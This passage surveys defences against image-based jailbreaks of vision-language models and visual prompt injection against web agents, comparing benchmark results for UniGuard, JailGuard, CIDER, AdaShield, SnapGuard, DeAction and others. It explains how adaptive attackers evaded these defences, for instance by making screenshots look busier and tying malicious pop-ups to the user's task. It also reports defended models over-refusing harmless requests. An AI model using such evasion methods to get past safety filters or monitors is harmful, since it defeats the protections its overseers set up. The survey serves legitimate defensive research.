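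As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the adaptive attack on BlueSuffix is cruder than even BPDA, which runs the purifier while it searches. The classifier results therefore give good reason to expect that a stronger attack would find pictures whose adversarial changes survive DiffPure, but they do not measure how often such pictures would jailbreak a model protected by all of BlueSuffix. A robust accuracy of 46.8% is still useful protection, since attacks of this strength usually reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to about zero. An attacker would also have to get past the rewriter and the suffix. But BAP allows pixel changes four times as large as those in the CIFAR-10 tests, and larger changes are harder to remove without damaging the picture.

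### UniGuard

UniGuard, from the same period, also protects both inputs but adds to the picture instead of cleaning it. Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, looked for a fixed pattern of noise $v$ that makes harmful sentences $c_i$ less likely when the model sees an adversarial picture $v_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\min_{v}\;\sum_{i}\log p\big(c_i\mid x_{\text{sys}},\,v_{\text{adv}}+v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

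Here $x_{\text{sys}}$ is the system prompt. This is the image counterpart of a protective suffix. UniGuard also adds a protective suffix, either a string found by search or a handwritten instruction not to include harmful content. Running UniGuard adds hardly any computation, whereas DiffPure runs a diffusion model on every image.

The table gives the success rate of an image attack on LLaVA-1.5 when it is combined with text prompts that tend to draw out offensive language. It also gives the model's accuracy on 1,000 harmless questions about pictures. Both figures are percentages.

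| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Slight blur | 39.0 | 80.1 |
| Heavy compression | 37.7 | 78.1 |
| DiffPure | 40.4 | 41.2 |
| UniGuard, optimised text | 25.2 | 81.8 |
| UniGuard, handwritten text | 25.7 | 77.2 |

In this test, DiffPure stopped no more attacks than a slight blur and halved the model's accuracy. Oh and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own defence, UniGuard, and it might do better with less noise. But BlueSuffix uses the same purifier, and the harmless prompts it was tested on could not have revealed such a loss of accuracy. UniGuard's own noise was less effective without the text. At the strongest setting, the noise alone let through 38.8% of attacks, about the same as the blur.

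In these tests, an attack succeeded if Perspective API rated the answer above 0.5 for toxicity or a related quality, such as profanity. This measure suits prompts designed to provoke insults, but calm instructions for a crime could pass as safe. The UniGuard and BlueSuffix figures are therefore not comparable.

Oh and colleagues report no adaptive attack on UniGuard. They write that only developers and administrators can see the final prompt, so the defence relies partly on secrecy. UniGuard adds the same noise to every picture, so an attacker who learned the pattern could largely cancel it by subtracting it beforehand. As with PAT's prefix, secrecy would not stop an attacker who needs only the model's replies.

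An independent test shows that protection varies widely between attacks, even those not designed to defeat the defence. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) put UniGuard in front of GPT-4o. It reduced the success rate of CS-DJ, an attack that distracts the model with altered images, from 23.0% to 3.5%. Against MML, which disguises the request by encoding it, the rate fell only from 56.6% to 49.5%. MLLM-Protector, a program that checks and rewrites harmful answers, reduced MML to 0.3% but CS-DJ only to 14.9%. A paper that tested either defence against only one of these attacks could find it highly effective or largely ineffective, depending on the attack.

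### Attacks published since

Jia and colleagues' benchmark covers 15 defences, but not BlueSuffix. As of December 2026, no published attack appears to have been designed to defeat BlueSuffix either. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) tests a recent attack on GPT-4o behind four other defences and finds that it stays effective without being tuned to any of them. The adaptive test by BlueSuffix's own developers therefore remains the only one, and the lack of a published break may just mean that nobody has tried.

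The closest candidate is an attack that BlueSuffix's own developers, Zhao, Zheng and Ma, describe in a 2025 paper. It has the same structure as BlueSuffix but the opposite goal, combining an optimised image, a GPT-4o rewriter and a GPT-2 suffix generator trained with a reward for harmful answers. The rewriter surrounds the request with language that sounds like a safety measure, which misleads the model into treating the request as legitimate. This exploits an effect seen in the BlueSuffix ablation, where rewritten prompts sometimes became stronger jailbreaks.

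With a single attempt per request, the attack succeeded on 82% of MM-SafetyBench questions to LLaVA, compared with 61% for BAP, and on 36% to 58% of requests to Gemini, depending on the benchmark and the source of the picture. The paper reports no test against BlueSuffix, although it uses the same four models and four benchmarks. A simple first step would be to run its prompts through the defence. A stronger test would train the attacking suffix generator with BlueSuffix in place, rewarding it only for prompts that still work after the defence rewrites them and adds its protective suffix.

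## Screening images and warning the model: JailGuard, CIDER and AdaShield

BlueSuffix alters every picture and request it receives, including harmless ones. Two other defences for vision-language models, JailGuard (2023) and CIDER (2024), try to recognise attacks and refuse them, leaving other inputs alone. AdaShield (2024) puts a written warning before the request and relies on the model to act on the warning, without screening the input.

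### How the three defences work

JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input, for instance by rotating the picture, and has the model answer each one. If the answers differ too much, JailGuard flags the input as an attack. SmoothLLM also relies on attacks being more fragile than ordinary inputs, but it takes a vote among the answers instead of checking how much they differ.

A simplified calculation shows what this can miss. Suppose every answer is either a refusal or a harmful reply, and each altered copy gets a harmful reply with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that two answers disagree is then

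$$2p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero at $p=1$. If an attack works on 95% of altered copies, two answers disagree less than 10% of the time. A model with little safety training creates the same difficulty, because it complies with every copy.

CIDER targets pictures with optimised pixel changes. Its premise is that the optimisation moves some of the harmful meaning into the noise, so the picture becomes more similar to the harmful request. CIDER turns the text and the picture into lists of numbers, $e_t$ and $e_x$, that represent their meaning. It then removes noise from the picture with a diffusion model, much as BlueSuffix's purifier does, and computes new numbers $e_{x'}$. In simplified form, it flags the input if the similarity drops by more than a threshold $\tau$:

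$$\cos(e_t,e_x)-\cos(e_t,e_{x'})>\tau .$$

CIDER has little to detect in a picture of printed text, because the text stays legible after denoising. It might also miss a picture optimised to encourage harmful answers in general, because such a picture need not resemble any particular request.

AdaShield comes in two versions. AdaShield-S uses one handwritten warning for every request. AdaShield-A uses a language model to refine warnings, then chooses one to suit each request. "Adaptive" in the defence's full name refers to this choice of warning, not to testing against adaptive attacks.

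### One benchmark, different attacks

In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested all three defences on six small open models with the same 200 HarmBench requests. JailGuard and CIDER only detect attacks, so they added a step that refuses whatever the detector flags. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the six models. FigStep prints the request in the picture. The MM-SafetyBench attack combines a printed phrase with an illustration, and HADES adds optimised pixel changes to a similar picture. The other attacks use only pixel changes. A dash marks a combination that Weng and colleagues did not run.

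| Attack | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1 | 12.0 | – | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2 | 11.7 | – | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| HADES | 26.4 | 16.3 | – | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| VisualAdv, small changes | 36.5 | 24.1 | 4.3 | – | – |
| VisualAdv, larger changes | 36.6 | 26.5 | 12.0 | – | – |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 39.8 | 25.9 | 2.8 | – | – |
| ImgJP | 42.1 | 20.8 | 2.7 | – | – |
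| AttackVLM | 38.1 | 19.6 | – | – | – |

A defence's result depends heavily on the attack it is tested against. JailGuard's 24.1%, CIDER's 12.0% and AdaShield's 3.5% and 2.0% come from three different attacks. Averaged over every attack each defence faced, the figures are 19.6% for JailGuard, 5.5% for CIDER, 4.6% for AdaShield-S and 1.9% for AdaShield-A.

Even these averages can't be used to rank CIDER against AdaShield, because the two were tested on different attacks. JailGuard was tested on all eight attacks, so it can be compared fairly with each of them. On the four pixel attacks used to test CIDER, JailGuard let through 24.3% and CIDER 5.5%. On the three attacks used to test AdaShield, JailGuard let through 13.3%.

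The optimised pictures used in the pixel attacks added little overall. With no defence, a plain harmful request with a blank picture succeeded 39.9% of the time, about as often as the optimised pictures did. The optimised pictures did help on InstructBLIP, where they succeeded between 27.0% and 47.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for a blank one. On the larger MiniGPT-4, the blank picture succeeded more often than any optimised one. Many of the pictures were optimised on a different model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pictures seldom work on other models.

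This matters for CIDER because an attacker could send the blank picture. Denoising would barely change it, so CIDER would probably let it through. The benchmark doesn't test this combination.

A low success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the attack. Given a FigStep picture, InstructBLIP just repeated the printed words, and MiniGPT-4 replied that it could not generate images. Weng and colleagues warn against treating such failures as evidence of safety. A more capable model might read the picture correctly and comply.

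They also tested VLGuard, a set of safety examples for retraining a vision-language model. After this training, all eight attacks had a 0% success rate against two LLaVA models. The same training was much less effective on Qwen-VL, where FigStep still succeeded 33% of the time.

### Performance on harmless questions

Weng and colleagues measured ordinary usefulness with MM-Vet, which has 218 harmless questions about pictures. The questions cover skills such as reading text, judging positions and doing arithmetic. The scores below are out of 100.

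| Model | No defence | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 49.5 | 50.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 29.9 | – |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 22.7 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 19.7 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 24.7 | – |

Both detectors reduced the average score by more than a third, from 29.8 to 18.4 with JailGuard and to 19.4 with CIDER. Weng and colleagues attribute the loss to false alarms. These are likely when JailGuard rotates an image, because turning a picture on its side may well change the answer to a question about a sign or a position.

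False alarms also cast doubt on JailGuard's best detection results. It caught between 62.5% and 86.5% of attacks on Qwen-VL, depending on the attack, but only 26.5% to 45.5% on LLaVA-1.5. Weng and colleagues suggest that JailGuard needs a model with good safety training, which Qwen-VL has. But JailGuard also halved Qwen-VL's score on harmless questions, so it may have been flagging more inputs of every kind. The LLaVA-1.6 results are better evidence for JailGuard, because it detected 43% to 76% of attacks with almost no loss on MM-Vet.

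AdaShield-A reduced the average usefulness score only from 29.8 to 29.5, but it halved the score on LLaVA-1.5. Weng and colleagues describe its effect on usefulness as minimal to positive, which is true of the average but not of LLaVA-1.5.

In *DefenSee*, Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) measured how often AdaShield made models refuse the ordinary questions in MM-Vet. AdaShield-A refused 13.1% of them on MiniGPT-4 and 28.2% on a LLaVA model, while AdaShield-S refused 19.0% and 30.3%. On the same LLaVA model, both versions had attack success rates of 0.5% or less on MM-SafetyBench. Reporting only the attack success rate would hide the fact that the model refused more than a quarter of ordinary questions.

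Wang and colleagues compared AdaShield with their own defence, DefenSee, which describes the picture in words and asks the model to look for a threat. DefenSee refused 12.2% and 13.8% of the questions. AdaShield is much simpler to run and added only about a tenth of a second to a five-second response time. JailGuard is slower than both AdaShield and CIDER. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured 15 to 21 seconds per input for JailGuard and about one second for CIDER.

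### The safety paradox

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, start from a puzzling pattern in published results, where simple attacks succeed on most vision-language models but simple defences cut the same attacks' success rates to almost zero. In their own tests of six undefended models, FigStep succeeded 32% to 66% of the time and MM-SafetyBench 60% to 87%. AdaShield's developers reported that AdaShield-A cut FigStep's success rate on CogVLM from 85.2% to 0% and MM-SafetyBench's from 83.6% to 1.4%. VLGuard's developers reported that their training cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.4% to 0%.

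Guo and colleagues attribute the ease of attack to the picture. Inside three LLaVA models, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups when the input was text alone, but the groups overlapped much more when it included a picture. The researchers conclude that the language model keeps most of its safety training when developers connect it to an image encoder, but that the training works less well on input that combines text and pictures.

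The first of their two explanations for the ease of defence is over-refusal. They asked defended models to describe harmless pictures and, in a separate test, to answer MM-SafetyBench questions reworded to remove the harmful content. Models trained with VLGuard and models using AdaShield-S both refused these inputs at high rates. Some of the reworded questions made no sense without their original picture, so Guo and colleagues rely mainly on the increase in refusals over the undefended model.

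The second part concerns the judges. Guo and colleagues compared a list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge reports a jailbreak. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the kappa values were negative or close to 0.

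Kappa can make judges look worse than they are when jailbreaks are rare. If two judges each flag two responses out of 100, and flag different ones, they agree on 96% of responses but have a kappa of about −0.02. But they disagree about every response that either one flagged, and those responses determine the attack success rate.

Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence with a sham defence, which told three models to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". On FigStep, the measured attack success rate fell almost to zero for all three, although the instruction did not tell them to withhold anything. On the harmless MM-Vet questions, the measured refusal rate rose from 0% to nearly 100% because the phrase list counted correct answers as refusals. The accuracy of the best model, InternVL2, fell only slightly.

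The phrase list also counts some refusals as failures. In another experiment, text-only language models judged requests from the VLGuard data. When the researchers added a description of the picture, Qwen2.5's apparent failure rate on harmful requests with safe pictures rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. They read the responses and found that Qwen2.5 had often declined in words not on the list.

Weng and colleagues found a different disagreement between two model-based judges. GPT-4 gave FigStep a 51.7% success rate on undefended models, while the HarmBench classifier gave it 25.1%. For ImgJP, the figures were much closer, at 46.1% and 42.1%. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often described the harmful content in a FigStep image without carrying out the request, and that only GPT-4 counted this as harmful.

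The sham defence shows that a near-zero score can be worthless, but it does not show that AdaShield's or VLGuard's scores are. Their MMJ-Bench scores are low even though they come from the HarmBench classifier, which detects harmful content. Over-refusal is therefore the more important explanation for those results. Guo and colleagues' evidence of over-refusal may be somewhat inflated, because a phrase list could count a full answer with a cautious opening as a refusal.

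Many of the test requests are also easy to recognise as harmful without seeing the picture. Using only the text, Llama-3.1-8B let through just 0.7% of the requests in VLSafe, a set that pairs harmful questions with ordinary photographs. It let through 77.7% of the MM-SafetyBench questions whose pictures contain a printed phrase, or 38.3% when it also had a description of the picture. Guo and colleagues propose putting such a text model in front of a vision-language model, but they present this more as a sign of how easy the benchmarks are than as a better defence.

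### Refusing more or telling requests apart

A defence can refuse more harmful requests without getting any better at recognising them, simply by refusing more of everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tried to separate these two effects. They asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would refuse or answer each request, and used the probability it gave to refusing. For a set of requests $D$, the effect of a defence $\delta$ is the change in the average:

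$$\text{shift}(D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[p(\text{refuse}\mid x,\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[p(\text{refuse}\mid x)\big].$$

They calculated this for harmful and harmless requests separately, and also measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were.

Written warnings and safety training made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but did not necessarily widen the gap between them. Long and colleagues call this a safety shift, and they group AdaShield with the warnings. Having the model first describe the picture or analyse the user's intention did widen the gap, which they call harmfulness discrimination. Random changes to the picture or text had little effect on either measure, though the requests tested lacked the fragile noise that such changes are meant to disrupt.

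They then let the models answer. The table gives the percentages of harmful requests stopped and harmless requests answered for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MOSSBench contains many harmless requests that look suspicious. The safety training in the fifth and sixth rows used a data set that discusses risks, whereas VLGuard concentrates on refusals.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful stopped | Harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful stopped | Harmless answered |
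|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 98 | 14 | 97 |
| Warning to be responsible | 12 | 96 | 32 | 96 |
| Picture description | 9 | 98 | 21 | 98 |
| Intention analysis | 7 | 98 | 20 | 99 |
| Safety training | 20 | 95 | 50 | 88 |
| Warning and safety training | 56 | 93 | 61 | 72 |
| VLGuard training | 100 | 9 | 90 | 21 |
| VLGuard and general training | 97 | 43 | 76 | 58 |

The methods that better separate harmful from harmless requests hardly improved safety in practice. On the larger LLaVA model, they stopped 26% or 27% of harmful MOSSBench requests, compared with 30% with no defence. The simple warning did better on the small model, where it stopped 18 percentage points more harmful requests and only one point more harmless ones.

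A general shift towards refusal can therefore still be useful. If the model is already closer to refusing harmful requests than harmless ones, a small shift makes it refuse many more harmful requests while still answering most harmless ones. This would also explain why a warning and safety training together stopped 56% of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, but only 12% and 20% separately. A larger shift starts to make the model refuse harmless requests too, as the 72% on MOSSBench shows.

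The VLGuard rows show that a test of ordinary usefulness can miss refusals of harmless requests. In MMJ-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard training had a 0% attack success rate and no drop in its MM-Vet score. Long and colleagues found that the same kind of model answered at most 43% of the harmless requests in their MM-SafetyBench test, even with general data mixed into its training. MM-Vet questions seldom sound dangerous, so they do not show whether a model has learned to refuse a whole subject.

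### A detector's worst attack

Liang and colleagues tested detectors on five attacks and reported the average and worst area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe input. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give attacks lower danger scores than safe inputs.

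The next table gives their results on LLaVA-1.6. GradSafe and HiddenDetect, unlike JailGuard and CIDER, examine the model's internal calculations. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks each detector catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of safe inputs.

| Detector | AUROC, average | AUROC, worst attack | Caught, average (%) | Caught, worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
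| CIDER | 0.45 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 0 |
| JailGuard | 0.73 | 0.62 | 11.0 | 1.8 |
| GradSafe | 0.73 | 0.06 | 56.8 | 0 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.87 | 0.45 | 49.1 | 0 |

HiddenDetect has the best average AUROC, but JailGuard does best when each detector is judged on its worst attack. GradSafe perfectly separated one attack from the safe inputs, but with another it almost always rated the safe inputs as more dangerous than the attack. An attacker who can choose the method will use one that the detector misses. At a false-alarm rate that a busy service might tolerate, every detector in the table misses at least one attack almost every time.

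CIDER did worst on LLaVA-1.6 against MML, which it wasn't designed to detect because MML uses no pixel noise. But it also scored only 0.35 on LLaVA-1.6 against VisualAdv, a pixel attack it had almost stopped in MMJ-Bench. It scored 0.84 against the same attack on a newer Qwen model. The two studies used different requests and safe pictures, which may explain part of the conflict, but a detector whose performance varies this much between settings would be hard to deploy.

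Test results also depend on the choice of safe inputs. When Liang and colleagues kept the attacks the same but replaced one set of harmless questions with MM-Vet2, a successor to MM-Vet, JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 fell from 0.73 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

Liang and colleagues' own detector, Learning to Detect, looks for signs of danger in many layers of the model and flags patterns unlike those of safe inputs. It scored at least 0.9997 on every attack and model with the first safe set, but its worst score with MM-Vet2 was 0.89. Neither safe set consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the detector may partly be recognising unusual subjects. They did not test any attack that tries to imitate the internal pattern of a safe input, which they list as a limitation.

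An obvious adaptive test for JailGuard would use UltraBreak's pictures, which already have to survive random rotation during the search.

### Attacks that retry against the defence

The attacks in MMJ-Bench and in the tests by Guo, Liang and Wang and their colleagues did not use feedback from the defence. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) tests three attacks that revise the picture and text after seeing the defended system's reply. The table gives their success rates against GPT-4o on MM-SafetyBench, in per cent. VisCo had up to four rounds, IDEATOR three and MAMJ, the paper's own attack, two.

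| Attack | No defence | AdaShield | VLMGuard-R1 | Llama Guard 4 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisCo | 54.2 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 44.2 |
| IDEATOR | 61.9 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 49.6 |
| MAMJ | 82.0 | 52.7 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 64.2 |

AdaShield let through about 2% of attacks in MMJ-Bench but between 39% and 53% here. The protected models differ, but GPT-4o was not an easy target, since even without any defence the older fixed attacks, including FigStep and HADES, succeeded on only 10% to 14% of requests. AdaShield still cut MAMJ's success rate by 29 percentage points.

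These attacks are only partly adaptive. MAMJ's developers trained it against undefended GPT-4o and did not retrain or retune it for any of the four defences. An attacker who did could probably do better, so 52.7% for AdaShield and 54.2% for Llama Guard 4 are lower bounds on the worst case.

LlavaGuard stopped the fewest attacks of the four. On illegal activity, MAMJ's success rate was 87.6% without a defence, 84.5% with LlavaGuard and 60.8% with Llama Guard 4. LlavaGuard is designed to assess the safety of pictures, for instance when cleaning a data set. It suits photographs of violence or weapons better than pictures whose only harmful feature is the instruction they contain. Its poor result may also come from using it outside its purpose, because this test counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer passed the guard.

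Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, deliberately use innocent-looking pictures. In their visual cipher, coloured shapes stand for words, and the model must decode the request before answering. A filter that looks for harmful scenes would find only shapes. The researchers ran this attack and several older ones on six models from 2025 and 2026, whose developers have since released newer versions. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded.

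| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 45.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| HADES | 9.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 11.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 44.6 | 60.8 |
| Visual cipher | 40.9 | 8.2 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Same cipher in text | 10.7 | 5.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 86.8 | 84.9 |

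The older attacks are now weak against several models, so a low success rate for them is poor evidence that a defence works. The most effective attack also varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the visual cipher fairly well, but it complied with 48.6% of requests when a picture, such as a book cover, showed a harmless word in place of the telltale word and the context suggested the original.

Azulay and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a gap between safety training on text and on images. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits that explanation, since the cipher worked four times as often in pictures as in text. On the other models, the success rates were much closer, so the attack's success there seems to come mostly from the cipher itself. Some attacks failed because the model misunderstood them rather than refused, and Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become stronger as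 models get better at interpreting pictures.

Their scoring was stricter than in much of the earlier work. Three language models judged each response, a majority decided, and ties went to the lowest score. All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 cases. Only 3.8% of the disagreements were between a refusal and full compliance.

Azulay and colleagues did not adapt these attacks to a separate defence. In a small follow-up, they used Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a text-only classifier, to check the answers to the visual cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. However, the cipher attack has the model write out the decoded request before answering it, which made harmful answers unusually easy to detect, and no attacker was trying to evade the filter.

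## Screenshot defences for web agents

Few researchers have let an attacker adapt to a defence that inspects images. One of the largest such tests, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, is for web agents, which are models that click and type on websites for a user. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page that the agent visits.

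Some of the lessons also apply to image jailbreaks. A defence that relies on how a picture looks, or on telltale phrases in it, has the same weakness whoever the attacker is. The success rates do not apply to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to convey the harmful request to the model, and a filter that understands the input as well as the model does may recognise it. In AdaptiveVPI, by contrast, the harmful part is the address behind a button, which the screenshot doesn't show.

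### The pages and the attacker

The benchmark has 360 mock pages, 180 for each of two kinds of agent. Browser agents receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. Screenshot-only agents choose coordinates to click. Each page shows a screenshot of one of ten real websites, such as Walmart or the BBC, with one of six pop-ups on top. The pop-ups ask the agent to prove it is human, to sign in, or to allow notifications or a browser extension. Zhang and colleagues paired each pop-up with three possible goals: a file download, a fake sign-in page and a page that asks for permission.

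The pop-ups look routine, unlike the blunter ones in earlier benchmarks. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts the malicious task in the pop-up, email or chat message itself, such as an instruction to find a file with bank details and copy them into a form.

The fixed attack uses the same default pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the pop-up and chooses one of a few backgrounds. It has access to the defence's design, including its prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. It can try up to ten versions of a page, including the default, and receives the defence's explanation or the agent's response after each failure. Zhang and colleagues then ran the chosen version three more times so that one lucky success during the search could not inflate the score. The attacking model was Qwen3-VL-8B, the small open model that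 also ran the agents. A stronger model would probably do better.

### Three measures of success

AdaptiveVPI measures how far each attack gets before the defence steps in. Let $\alpha$ be the step at which the defence first raises an alarm or blocks an action, with $\alpha=\infty$ if it never does. At step $s$, the agent is on the page with address $u_s$ and proposes action $a_s$. The first two measures are

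$$\text{Diversion}=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, s\le\alpha:\ \text{host}(u_s)=h\big],$$

$$\text{Engagement}=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, s<\alpha:\ \text{host}(u_s)=h \text{ and } a_s\in\mathcal{A}\big].$$

Here $h$ is the attacker's site and $\mathcal{A}$ contains actions such as clicking and typing. If the defence raises an alarm as soon as the agent arrives, the run counts as a diversion but not as an engagement. The third measure, compromise, requires the agent to request the file, type something into the sign-in page or submit the permission before any alarm. All three measures come from logs, without a judge model. Downloads start with the click on the pop-up and have no landing page, so they count only towards compromise.

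SnapGuard, a screenshot detector, shows why one yes-or-no score is not enough. When it protected screenshot-only agents against the fixed attack, the agent reached the landing page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but never acted there. SnapGuard would usually fail if a test counted clicks on the pop-up, but would score perfectly if the test counted completed sign-ins and permissions. It recognised the landing pages only after the agent had clicked through to them, which was too late to stop downloads. About 73% of the downloads succeeded, and they made up all of the 24.3% compromise rate.

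The stages also separate a defence's effect from the agent's own limitations. When Zhang and colleagues ran an undefended browser agent on the VPI-Bench pop-ups, it tried to follow the malicious instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed them in only 35.1%. It mostly failed at editing or deleting files.

### How three of the defences work

SnapGuard looks for screenshots that are unusually plain. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, reason that injected content tends to smooth out a page's fine detail. If $g$ is the size of the change in brightness at a pixel, SnapGuard computes the variance over the whole image,

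$$\phi=\mathbb{E}[g^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2,$$

and flags the page if $\phi$ is below 4,450. It also inverts near-white areas to bring out faint text, reads the text, and searches for phrases that push an agent to act, such as a request for a password. On eight existing attacks it caught 66% of the malicious images and flagged 9% of the harmless ones, or 14% of harmless screenshots. JailGuard, the jailbreak detector, caught 8% in the same tests. Du and colleagues say that an attacker could refine a page using feedback, but they tested only fixed collections.

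DeAction, described in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), checks each action before the agent takes it. A quick first check approves actions plainly needed for the user's task. For any other action, a language model checks the screenshot for injected instructions, interprets the action, predicts its consequences and assesses whether it serves the task. If it doesn't, DeAction sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent proposes another action. On three agents, DeAction cut the success rates of existing attacks from 60% to 6%, 42% to 4% and 32% to 2%.

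In-Context Defense adds worked examples to the agent's conversation. Each malicious example shows a deceptive page, an analysis of the risk and then a safe action. Yang, Ci and Shou (2025), in *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents*, report that this cut a pop-up attack's success rate from 58.3% to 5.1%. In a separate comparison, the rate was 0.3% when the agent analysed the risk before planning and 5.7% when it planned first, because it sometimes chose the malicious click and then justified it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one but still follow it during a task, which may be why prompting the agent to check for risks first helps.

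### Before and after adaptation

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 defence configurations on browser agents and 10 on screenshot-only agents. The table gives compromise rates as percentages. WARD is a trained detector that comes in two sizes. The simple detectors come from *WAInjectBench* (2025). The written warnings tell the agent to ignore pop-ups or injected instructions.

| Defence | Browser: fixed | Browser: adaptive | Screenshot-only: fixed | Screenshot-only: adaptive |
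|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| WARD, two sizes | 87.0–88.7 | 92.0–95.4 | 91.5–92.0 | 96.1–96.3 |
| Simple detectors | 89.3 | 94.3–95.9 | 92.0 | 95.9–96.9 |
| Three written warnings | 89.4–93.7 | 94.8–97.4 | 96.5–98.7 | 98.7–99.3 |

The paper's main result is that adaptive attacks succeed about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. That average includes many configurations that offered little protection to begin with. In 16 of the 21, the fixed attack already succeeded at least 87% of the time, which left almost nothing for an adaptive attacker to remove. Before adaptation, the average success rate was already 81% on browser agents and 78% on screenshot-only agents. SnapGuard alone accounts for more than half of the increase on browser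 agents, and SnapGuard, DeAction and In-Context Defense together account for over four fifths of the increase on screenshot-only agents.

The simple detectors serve as an accidental control, because they never raised an alarm on the fixed pages and the agents behaved as if they had no defence. The attacker's search still increased the compromise rate for browser agents from 89.3% to about 95%, presumably by making the pop-ups more persuasive. The similar increases against WARD are therefore not evidence that the attacker learned to evade it.

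The SnapGuard result is real evidence of evasion. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages came from its check for plain images. Browser agents' screenshots had uniform borders, which pushed most pages below the threshold, so the 15.9% depended partly on the test's layout. The attacker saw the measured value after each failure. In one case it replaced a landing page's plain background with a screenshot of the real website, and the page passed. Most outsiders would not get such exact feedback, but Du and colleagues released their code, so an attacker could compute the value privately. Raising the threshold would not help much, because the attacker can make a page look as busy as the site it imitates.

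DeAction at first blocked many clicks on the notification and extension pop-ups because the clicks had nothing to do with the user's task. The attacker then tied the request to the task, for instance by presenting a permission as necessary for comparing television prices. Cao, Lim and colleagues had already found that attacks work much more often when they fit the user's task. On their email pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 96.7% of the time when the user wanted replies written, but 16.7% when the user wanted a summary.

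Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker version of DeAction than the published one. They used Qwen3-VL-8B as the guard model, whereas Ning and colleagues used GPT-5.1 Instant in their tests with live agents. They also ended the run at the first blocked action, so the agent could not correct itself. Ning and colleagues found that a weaker model in the main analysis made detection notably worse. The test shows that this version can be persuaded, but a stronger guard might be more resistant.

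In-Context Defense never helped browser agents. On screenshot-only agents, it still had some effect after attackers adapted, mostly where its examples matched the attack. The examples show an agent declining to enter a password, and agents were compromised 46.7% of the time on the sign-in pages, compared with about 81% for the other two goals. Yang and colleagues had tested examples that looked unlike the test attacks, and attack success stayed at 6.4%. But they chose those variations themselves and did not test an adaptive attacker who keeps looking for one that works.

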